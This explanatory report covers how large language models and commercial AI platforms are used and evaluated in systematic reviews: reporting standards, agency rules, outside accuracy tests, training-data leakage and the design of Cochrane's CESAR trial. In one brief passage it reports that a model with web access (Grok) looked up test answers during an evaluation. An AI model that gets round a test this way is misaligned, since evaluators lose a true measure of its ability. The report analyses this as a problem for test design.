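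Replacing one of two human screeners is riskier, because the review could miss studies that the second person would have caught. In screening, Cochrane requires a second person only for final eligibility decisions, so an LLM can replace the second screener for titles and abstracts. The joint statement doesn't say that an LLM can count as the required second person, so a Cochrane team should ask its editors before using one that way on full texts.

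Before screening starts, the team should:

1. Work through the handover framework, looking for independent tests on similar reviews.
2. Decide what sensitivity it will accept, and put the planned use of AI in the protocol.
3. Have two people screen a set of records without seeing the LLM's answers.
4. Improve the prompt on some of those records, then fix it and test it on the rest.
5. Run the test again to see whether the same records are kept.

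Thomas and Hair list both the separate test set and the stability check among their points about LLMs for RAISE 2. Testing on a new review also reduces the risk of leakage, where the model has already seen the test material in training. Kitchenham and colleagues report that, in a set of 29 papers, only one of the screening studies that used published reviews as benchmarks chose reviews that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

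Finding enough relevant records is the hard part. If an LLM's true sensitivity were 95%, its chance of keeping all n relevant records would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, the team would therefore need at least 59 relevant records in the test, with none missed. When 1% of records are relevant, that means about 5,900 randomly chosen records, more than half of the search results. Two people would have to screen all of them, so using the LLM for the rest would save little work.

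The team could add known relevant studies from an earlier version of the review, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones it hasn't found yet. It could also accept a less certain result. That is reasonable if the LLM only adds to one person's decisions, since even a mediocre second screener would recover some of the studies that person missed. A team that wants the LLM to replace a person needs much better evidence, and may have to get most of it from other reviews.

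During screening, the team should save the model's version, the prompt, the settings, the dates, how many records it sent at once, and every decision by the person, the LLM and whoever settled disagreements. If the developer changes the model, the team should repeat the test. The published review could then include a declaration like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | Model name, developer, exact version and dates of use |
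| Purpose | Second screener for titles and abstracts |
| Human oversight | One person screened every record before seeing the LLM's answers, and another settled disagreements |
| Justification | Two independent tests on similar reviews, plus the counts of correct and incorrect decisions from this review's own test |
| Limitations | The test had only 40 relevant records and few without abstracts |
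| Interests | No author has a financial interest in the developer |

The team must also check that it is allowed to upload the material. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a separate position statement from Cochrane's rapid review specialists, makes researchers responsible for confirming that fair use or a similar exception covers the upload and that the model complies with copyright and data protection standards. These checks matter more for full texts than for abstracts.

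### Health technology agencies

Health technology agencies assess treatments for public health systems, often using evidence the manufacturer submits. The manufacturer has a financial interest in the result, so these agencies have an extra reason to want to know how it used AI.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issued a position statement on AI in 2024, before the joint statement. It covers the use of AI to generate and report any evidence that NICE's evaluation programmes consider, not only systematic reviews. According to a King's College London library guide, one of its aims is to help NICE's committees and external assessors critique the use of AI. The NHS's *How can I be transparent about using generated AI content?* says that NICE expects the submitting organisation and authors to declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and report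 what people contributed. NICE also uses RAISE 1.

Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's statement on AI when writing its own. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, describes both agencies as emphasising transparency and rigour. The Canadian agency encourages using AI only where it is appropriate and valuable, a slightly higher standard than showing that it does no harm.

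The agencies may be better able than journals to enforce their rules. An assessor can question a company about its AI screening before the committee decides whether to recommend the drug, and the company has a strong incentive to answer. Journal editors have much less leverage over authors after publishing a review.

The United States may adopt similar rules. The National Academies have a project to update standards for systematic reviews in health care. At an April 2026 session, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, Thomas and Hair recommended that the standards include responsibility, rigour, transparent reporting and human oversight.

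### Competing checklists

PRISMA 2020 already asks authors to describe any automation tools they used for selecting studies, collecting data or assessing risk of bias. It predates ChatGPT, though, and doesn't ask for prompts or model versions. Several groups have proposed more detailed checklists, four of which Zabaleta and Lin compare with their own:

| Proposal | What it covers |
|---|---|
| PRISMA-trAIce | Which AI tool the team used, how people worked with it, its performance and its limitations |
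| L-PRISMA | Generative AI in screening and summarising |
| PRISMA-DFLLM | LLMs adapted to a particular field |
| PRISMA-AI | Reviews about AI in health care, whether or not the reviewers used AI |
| PRISMA-LLM | LLMs and other AI software at any stage of a review |

PRISMA-trAIce is the closest match for a team that used an AI tool in an ordinary review. PRISMA-LLM, published in September 2026, is more detailed. It has five levels of disclosure, from off-the-shelf software to groups of agents, and teams using more complex systems must report more. Zabaleta and Lin stress that these levels don't measure risk. For example, the second screener in the falls review might be a single prompt, which is only level 2, but it would need a stronger evaluation if it could exclude records by itself.

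Two other proposals combine reporting with advice on how to do the work. *ARISMA* (2026), from the University of Southern Denmark, treats AI as an assistant whose actions people can inspect, log and reverse. GUEST, Kitchenham and colleagues' guidelines for software engineering, has 51 recommendations, 23 of them specific to systematic reviews. It is stricter than RAISE on assessing risk of bias. GUEST allows generative AI only to check human work, whereas RAISE would let a team validate a tool for that task.

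The joint statement gives PRISMA and ROSES, which covers environmental reviews, as examples of reporting standards authors should follow, and doesn't name any of the newer checklists. An author could reasonably use PRISMA plus the declaration in the statement and ignore the rest. So many overlapping checklists may make reporting worse, since reviews that follow different ones will be harder to compare.

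### How much of the guidance rests on evidence?

Authors should take responsibility, disclose their methods and obey the law however accurate the AI is, so a better model wouldn't change most of their duties. The categories depend more on performance, and some could soon be out of date. The ban on synthesis by LLMs fits Polzak's results, but that test used models from 2025 or earlier.

Flemyng treats all LLMs alike on the grounds that they are "black boxes" whose inner workings are poorly understood. That isn't a very good reason by itself, because nobody can inspect a human screener's reasoning either, and testing a tool's output can show that it works even if its workings are obscure.

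A better argument for testing within each review is that performance varies so much between reviews. Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* describes a screening feature that the company withheld because its recall, which averaged 98%, was as low as 66% in some reviews. A team relying on the average could have missed about a third of the relevant studies without knowing.

The joint statement endorsing RAISE has 13 authors, nine of whom declare that they are also RAISE authors. This overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the advice wrong, but it means the statement isn't an independent assessment of RAISE.

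### Can anyone enforce it?

An editor can easily check whether a review names the model and its version and declares conflicts of interest, but the duty not to compromise rigour is much harder to enforce. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as "good enough", although Cochrane has set numerical limits for its own trial of AI tools. Two teams could therefore test the same LLM, find the same 88% sensitivity and reach opposite decisions about using it, and an editor would have no rule for choosing between them.

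Another weakness is that teams may cite a similar review as justification. If the first team's test was poor, later teams can repeat its mistake while appearing to follow the rules. Editors could prevent this by asking for the original test results.

Human oversight is the vaguest of the four expectations. Flemyng says a team that meets the other three has automatically met this one, because oversight is about consciously deciding to use AI and justifying that decision. A team using an LLM must still verify its output or validate it, so someone will read some of the answers. But the rule doesn't specify how many answers that person should read or how long they should have, and people often miss errors even when they check.

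The joint statement sets out no penalties and applies only to authors who publish with the four organisations. Many systematic reviews appear in other journals, which may have different rules on AI or none.

The closest evidence on compliance comes from Zabaleta and Lin, whose collection of papers on review automation ends in June 2025, five months before the joint statement. Among papers published since 2023, 44.4% of those that used only off-the-shelf software reported no evaluation of it, compared with 13.4% of those that simply prompted an LLM, 1.7% of those with more engineered LLM workflows, and none of those using retrieval, adapted models or agents. This is partly because people who build a complex system usually write a paper to evaluate it. But ordinary review teams are more likely to buy a product than to build a system, so reporting was probably weakest for the kind of tool they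 use most.

These figures can't show how many teams use AI without declaring it. If a reviewer pastes abstracts into a chatbot and records the answers as their own decisions, the published review will look the same as one done by hand. Even honest teams may not report their AI use fully, since many reviews already leave out information that PRISMA asks for. If a review has a protocol, an auditor could at least compare the AI use the team planned with the use it reported.

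## What evidence is still missing, and how could it be gathered?

The most important gap is that nobody has measured how often AI errors change a review's conclusions. There are also few independent tests of commercial tools, few tests inside working review teams, and little evidence from fields other than health. Reviewers also haven't agreed on how many errors are acceptable. CESAR, a Cochrane study, should help with several of these gaps, but its results don't seem to have been published by early December 2026.

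### Do AI errors change conclusions?

Most studies count errors, but a doctor needs to know whether the errors would have changed the review's advice. The earlier examples of lost trials showed that an error count is a poor guide to this. Gartlehner notes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that many people accept AI as long as it doesn't affect a review's findings, but that nobody has quantified the risk that it will.

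The otto-SR team came close to showing what effect AI mistakes alone would have when it reran 12 Cochrane reviews, but its results also reflected newly found studies and human corrections.

A cheap way to test whether AI errors change a review's conclusions would be to rerun finished meta-analyses with the AI's data in place of the human data. Researchers have long tested other shortcuts this way, such as leaving out trials that aren't in English, by recalculating the result without those trials. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as a changed conclusion. In the review of exercise classes, the smallest benefit worth paying for might be 5 falls prevented per 100 people. An error that moved the estimate from 10 to 8 wouldn't change the advice, but one that moved it from 6 to 4 would.

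This method would measure the AI's errors before anyone had checked its output, so it would overstate the harm in a review with good oversight. Measuring the errors that remain after checking requires a test in a working review team.

### Outside tests of commercial platforms

Reviewers were already using automation tools before LLMs became common, often without knowing how good they were. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used such a tool. The biggest barrier to using them was a lack of knowledge about how well each tool performed.

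Vendors publish many performance figures, but outside tests can give very different ones. Elicit advertises 95% recall for searching, while the outside comparison described earlier found an average of 37.9%. Some of the difference may come from real improvements to the tool, since Elicit now runs Boolean searches as well as searches by meaning.

Pandey, Sood and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines*, compared ten commercial platforms with three reviews that people had carried out. They presented the results in November 2026 at ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference:

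| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of title and abstract screening | 46% to 100% |
| Sensitivity of full-text screening | 47% to 98% |
| Accuracy of data extraction | 30% to 81% |
| Time saved compared with two human reviewers | 33% to 47% |

In the earlier example with 100 relevant studies, a platform with the lowest reported sensitivity would miss 54 during abstract screening. The highest sensitivity, 100%, is less impressive than it looks because the platforms also had low specificity, meaning they failed to exclude a large share of the irrelevant studies.

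Pandey and colleagues all have ties to AstraZeneca, a drug company that needs such reviews, so they have more reason to find a platform's faults than its vendor does. But their conference abstract doesn't name the platforms, their models or the test dates, so a review team can't use it to choose a platform. The abstract concludes that people must check the output because of the low specificity. Low sensitivity is a better reason, and because it means that relevant records were rejected, people must check the rejected records too.

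Another outside test, the health economics case study mentioned earlier, used Nested Knowledge to repeat a conventional review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. The platform's screening model learned from 52 human decisions and then screened the other 1,307 records. Its sensitivity was between 82% and 87% at successive checks. The model kept 251 records, compared with 89 in the conventional review, and still missed four eligible ones.

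In data extraction, the platform got an average of 73% of items right and 13% wrong, and most of the rest were incomplete or missing. About 25% of the cost results were wrong, which is serious in a review about costs. At the full-text stage, the platform found only 17 of the 61 relevant papers, but this is weak evidence about the platform because it had no full-text screening function at the time, so the team improvised one from the extraction feature.

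Nested Knowledge's *NK Capabilities and Validations* (2025) reports 90% accuracy for extraction, compared with 73% in the case study. Both figures could be right, because the 90% is for a newer version of the feature and the case study covers a single topic. Performance also depends on settings. In a 2026 test that Nested Knowledge lists on its website, one screening mode had 99% sensitivity and 21% specificity, while another had 71% sensitivity and 46% specificity. A team that relied on the first mode's results but used the second could miss more than a quarter of the relevant studies.

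Most of these outside tests are also small. In *Give Us the Tools and We Will Finish the Job*, Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues tested another platform, EasySLR, on three reviews, the same number that Pandey and colleagues used. Testing on three reviews can expose a bad tool, but it can't show that a good one will work on a new topic. It would help if testers ran every platform on the same new reviews, repeated the test after major updates, and published the product's version and settings along with the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

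### Has the model already seen the answers?

Cochrane reviews are a convenient source of test questions because experts have already worked out the answers. Cochrane's *Data and tools* page offers downloads of the studies in each review, their results and the risk-of-bias judgements with the reasons for them. This material could therefore end up in an LLM's training data and inflate its score.

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* shows why researchers accept this risk. It took its correct answers from published decisions in open-access Cochrane reviews, so it could test searching on 7,532 studies from 888 reviews and abstract screening on 108 reviews. Having experts produce new answers for a test that large would be very expensive. Leakage may not have affected the results, but the large sample doesn't rule out that it did, because all 888 reviews could have been in a model's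 training data.

Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing two models. They would need some reviews that appeared before the newer model's training data ended and some that appeared afterwards. The older model's training data would have to end before either group appeared. Then:

leakage effect = (newer model's score on earlier reviews − its score on later reviews) − (the same difference for the older model)

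Suppose the newer model scores 96% on the earlier reviews and 90% on the later ones, while the older model scores 85% and 84%. Neither group could have been in the older model's training data, so its one-point drop suggests that the later reviews are slightly harder. About five points of the newer model's six-point drop could then be due to leakage. This estimate is rough because a change in difficulty may not affect both models equally.

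A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test, as Grok did in the prostate cancer study. The safest test therefore uses an unfinished review, whose answers don't exist yet. This is slow, since researchers have to wait for people to produce the answers, but it largely removes both problems.

### How CESAR works

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a study that tests AI tools in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews while their authors are working on them. The old versions of the reviews are public, but nobody has yet made the decisions about the new studies.

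The study compares three ways of doing title-and-abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction: two people working independently, people working with an AI tool, and the tool working alone. It assigns a tool to each review by block randomisation, which randomises in small batches to keep the number of reviews per tool balanced.

CESAR's design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested Covid-19 treatments. An ordinary trial would compare one fixed set of tools, which newer models might replace before the trial finished. In CESAR, all the tools share one protocol and one human comparison. At an interim analysis, the researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study.

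Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers. According to Cochrane, 18 passed the initial screening and the nine highest-scoring went to an advisory group, which removed two because they had no publicly available evaluations. Seven volunteers from Cochrane's joint AI Methods Group ranked the remaining seven proposals. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the other five remain in reserve. Cochrane says choosing the two tools is not an endorsement.

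For each tool, the researchers measure accuracy, usability and the time it takes to complete a task and check the results. The time measurement could still overstate how much time new users save if it leaves out training, which Cochrane's editor-in-chief has said takes a long time.

To measure stability, the researchers run each fully automated task ten times in one day and compare recall across the runs. Ten runs should measure stability much better than the two or three used in many earlier tests. But a single day is too short to detect changes in recall after a vendor updates its model, so the team would also need to repeat some tasks weeks later.

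The most original part is tracing how errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty ratings. The researchers first class each error as major, moderate or inconsequential, where a major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. If a tool entered 13 falls instead of 31, for example, they could recalculate the pooled effect and see whether the advice would change.

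CESAR's lead investigator, Gerald Gartlehner, has an institutional interest in one of the tools, Nested Knowledge. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* lists his affiliation with RTI International, a research institute that partners with Nested Knowledge and invested in the company in 2024. He declares no personal relationship with either tool and doesn't use them for reviews. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund the study.

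This interest doesn't invalidate the study, and fixed stopping limits leave less room for favouritism. But deciding whether an error is major takes judgement, so the people who classify errors shouldn't know which tool made them. Publishing the errors would let others check the classifications.

The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner also works, scheduled the project to run from 5 March to 30 November 2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later that year.

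### When CESAR drops a tool

CESAR needs numerical limits to decide whether to keep testing a tool. Gartlehner presented these to the US National Academies in April 2026:

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Also stop if the upper 95% confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | Below 90% | Below 98% |
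| Major extraction errors | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
| Usability score, from 0 to 100 | Below 57 | Below 75 |

In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng gives slightly different extraction limits: 92% and 97% for sensitivity, and 3% and 2% for major errors. Readers of CESAR's results should check which version the team applied.

The first of the two sensitivity limits removes tools whose measured sensitivity is clearly too low. The second removes a tool only if even the highest plausible estimate of its sensitivity is below the target.

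The second limit therefore depends heavily on the number of relevant studies. A screening tool that keeps 18 of 20 relevant studies has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its upper confidence limit is about 99%, so it stays in the study. A tool that keeps 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity, but its upper limit is only about 94%, so CESAR would drop it. It is reasonable for an interim analysis not to drop a tool on so little evidence, but staying in the study doesn't show that a tool has reached 95% sensitivity.

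The sensitivity limits come mainly from *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), which reports a survey of 92 people with an interest or experience in AI and evidence synthesis, conducted between 3 June and 2 July 2025. Respondents typically expected AI to reach 95% in data extraction and 90% in risk-of-bias assessment. For screening, they expected recall of 85% to 92.5%, depending on the type of review and how much confidence they needed in the result.

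CESAR's lower limit is the 25th percentile of respondents' expectations, so three quarters of the 92 respondents wanted more than that. Its upper limit is the 75th percentile, which only about 23 respondents wanted to exceed. Some respondents were also confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions.

The survey measured what people want from AI, which may differ from what a review needs or what human reviewers achieve. It was still worth doing, because any limit needs a starting point and Cochrane had no agreed standard.

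### Would human reviewers meet the extraction limit?

The best existing study of AI-assisted extraction suggests that human reviewers might not meet CESAR's limits for sensitivity. Gartlehner and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 89.4% when people verified Claude's output and 86.5% when people worked without AI, both below CESAR's first limit of 90%. The upper confidence bounds, 90.1% and 87.3%, are far below the second limit of 98%.

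CESAR doesn't apply its stopping rules to the human comparison group. It could therefore drop a tool that found 89% of the data and keep comparing other tools with people who found 87%. The second limit is called a non-inferiority margin, but in clinical trials that term normally means how much worse a new treatment may be than the control, whereas CESAR compares tools against a fixed target.

The sensitivities from the 2025 study may not carry over exactly, because they depend on the reference standard. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes its standard as "enhanced human data extraction", whereas CESAR's human comparison is two people working independently. A different way of deciding which answers are correct could change whether a tool falls above or below the limit.

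Suppose some papers contain 100 items that a review needs. People correctly record 87 and a tool correctly records 89, with 78 items in common. Together they have found 98. The scores then depend on which list serves as the answer key:

| Answer key | Tool's sensitivity | People's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The 87 items that people recorded | 89.7% | 100% |
| The 98 items that either recorded | 90.8% | 88.8% |

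The tool falls below the 90% threshold when scored against the first answer key and passes against the second, even though its output is the same. People's scores drop from perfect to below the threshold. The models in the 2025 study also date from 2023 and 2024, so its figures can't be used to predict how Laser AI or Nested Knowledge will perform now.

The limits on major errors are more relevant than ordinary sensitivity, which counts a missing publication year as much as a missing effect size. In the 2025 study, 2.5% of items had a major error with AI and 2.7% without it, both within the 3% limit.

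However, the second limit on major errors is confusing. As written, it applies to the upper confidence limit, which was 2.8% with AI and 3.1% without, so both would fail. But for an error rate, the optimistic end of the interval is the lower one, which was 2.2% with AI and 2.4% without. Both would pass a limit of 2.5% and fail one of 2%. Cochrane should clarify which end it means.

There is a reasonable case for holding AI to a higher standard than people, since one tool's mistakes could spread to hundreds of reviews. If that is the reason for the limit, Cochrane should say so. A better rule for deciding whether a tool can replace ordinary practice would compare the tool with CESAR's human group. For example, the rule could reject a tool that misses two percentage points more of the important data than people do. Researchers could then use evidence on how errors affect conclusions to judge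 whether two points is too many.

### What CESAR will leave open

CESAR is too small to establish that AI rarely changes a review's conclusions, even if its results are excellent. If AI errors changed no conclusions in 15 independent reviews, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would still be about 18%, using the same calculation as for a sample of rejected records. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 reviews for each tool, with no changed conclusions in any of them.

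The reviews are also a convenience sample, and the team plans an exploratory, descriptive analysis. The results will be most useful for finding serious problems and estimating how much a tool helps ordinary Cochrane authors. Other teams could use the same protocol and publish their data so that the results can be combined.

Updates may also make AI errors look less harmful than they would be in a new review. Suppose older trials carry 90% of the weight in a meta-analysis, new trials carry 10%, and both show 10 falls prevented. If a tool mistakenly doubles the effect in the new trials, the updated estimate rises from 10 to 11. In a review of only the new trials, it would rise to 20. CESAR's researchers could check this by recalculating each result with the new trials alone.

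CESAR won't show whether an agent can run a whole review, or how well a novice does with a general-purpose chatbot. Cochrane excluded tools with agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight, and gave lower priority to tools that need complicated prompts. These choices were sensible for a study of tools that authors could use immediately. CESAR also leaves out searching and written synthesis, two of the weakest areas in earlier tests.

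The other large gap is evidence from outside health. Even within health, some reviews are harder to automate than others. In *Automation of Literature Reviews*, Nowak (2026) contrasts the fairly repeatable reviews that drug companies need with comparisons of treatments, which vary more in their populations, outcomes and study designs. Nowak works for the company that makes Laser AI, but it is plausible that this variation makes automation harder. Reviews of schooling or housing policy may vary even more.

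The HEDCO Institute, an education research centre at the University of Oregon, used DistillerSR's AI screening in regularly updated reviews. It reports that the tool almost never rejected a study that might have belonged in a review and wrongly kept fewer than 0.5% of references. The institute was describing its own process, with thresholds it had chosen for its own topics, so another team would need to test the tool again.

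CESAR's protocol could be adapted for this. A researcher from the Stockholm Environment Institute co-wrote it, and Gartlehner encourages other review teams to use the design. The Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence could each choose a dozen ongoing reviews, have people and AI tools work on them separately, and trace the errors as CESAR does. They should include reviews with descriptive findings as well as meta-analyses, because recalculating a pooled effect can't show whether an error has changed a conclusion written in words. For the descriptive reviews, experts could write conclusions from each version of the data without knowing which came from AI.
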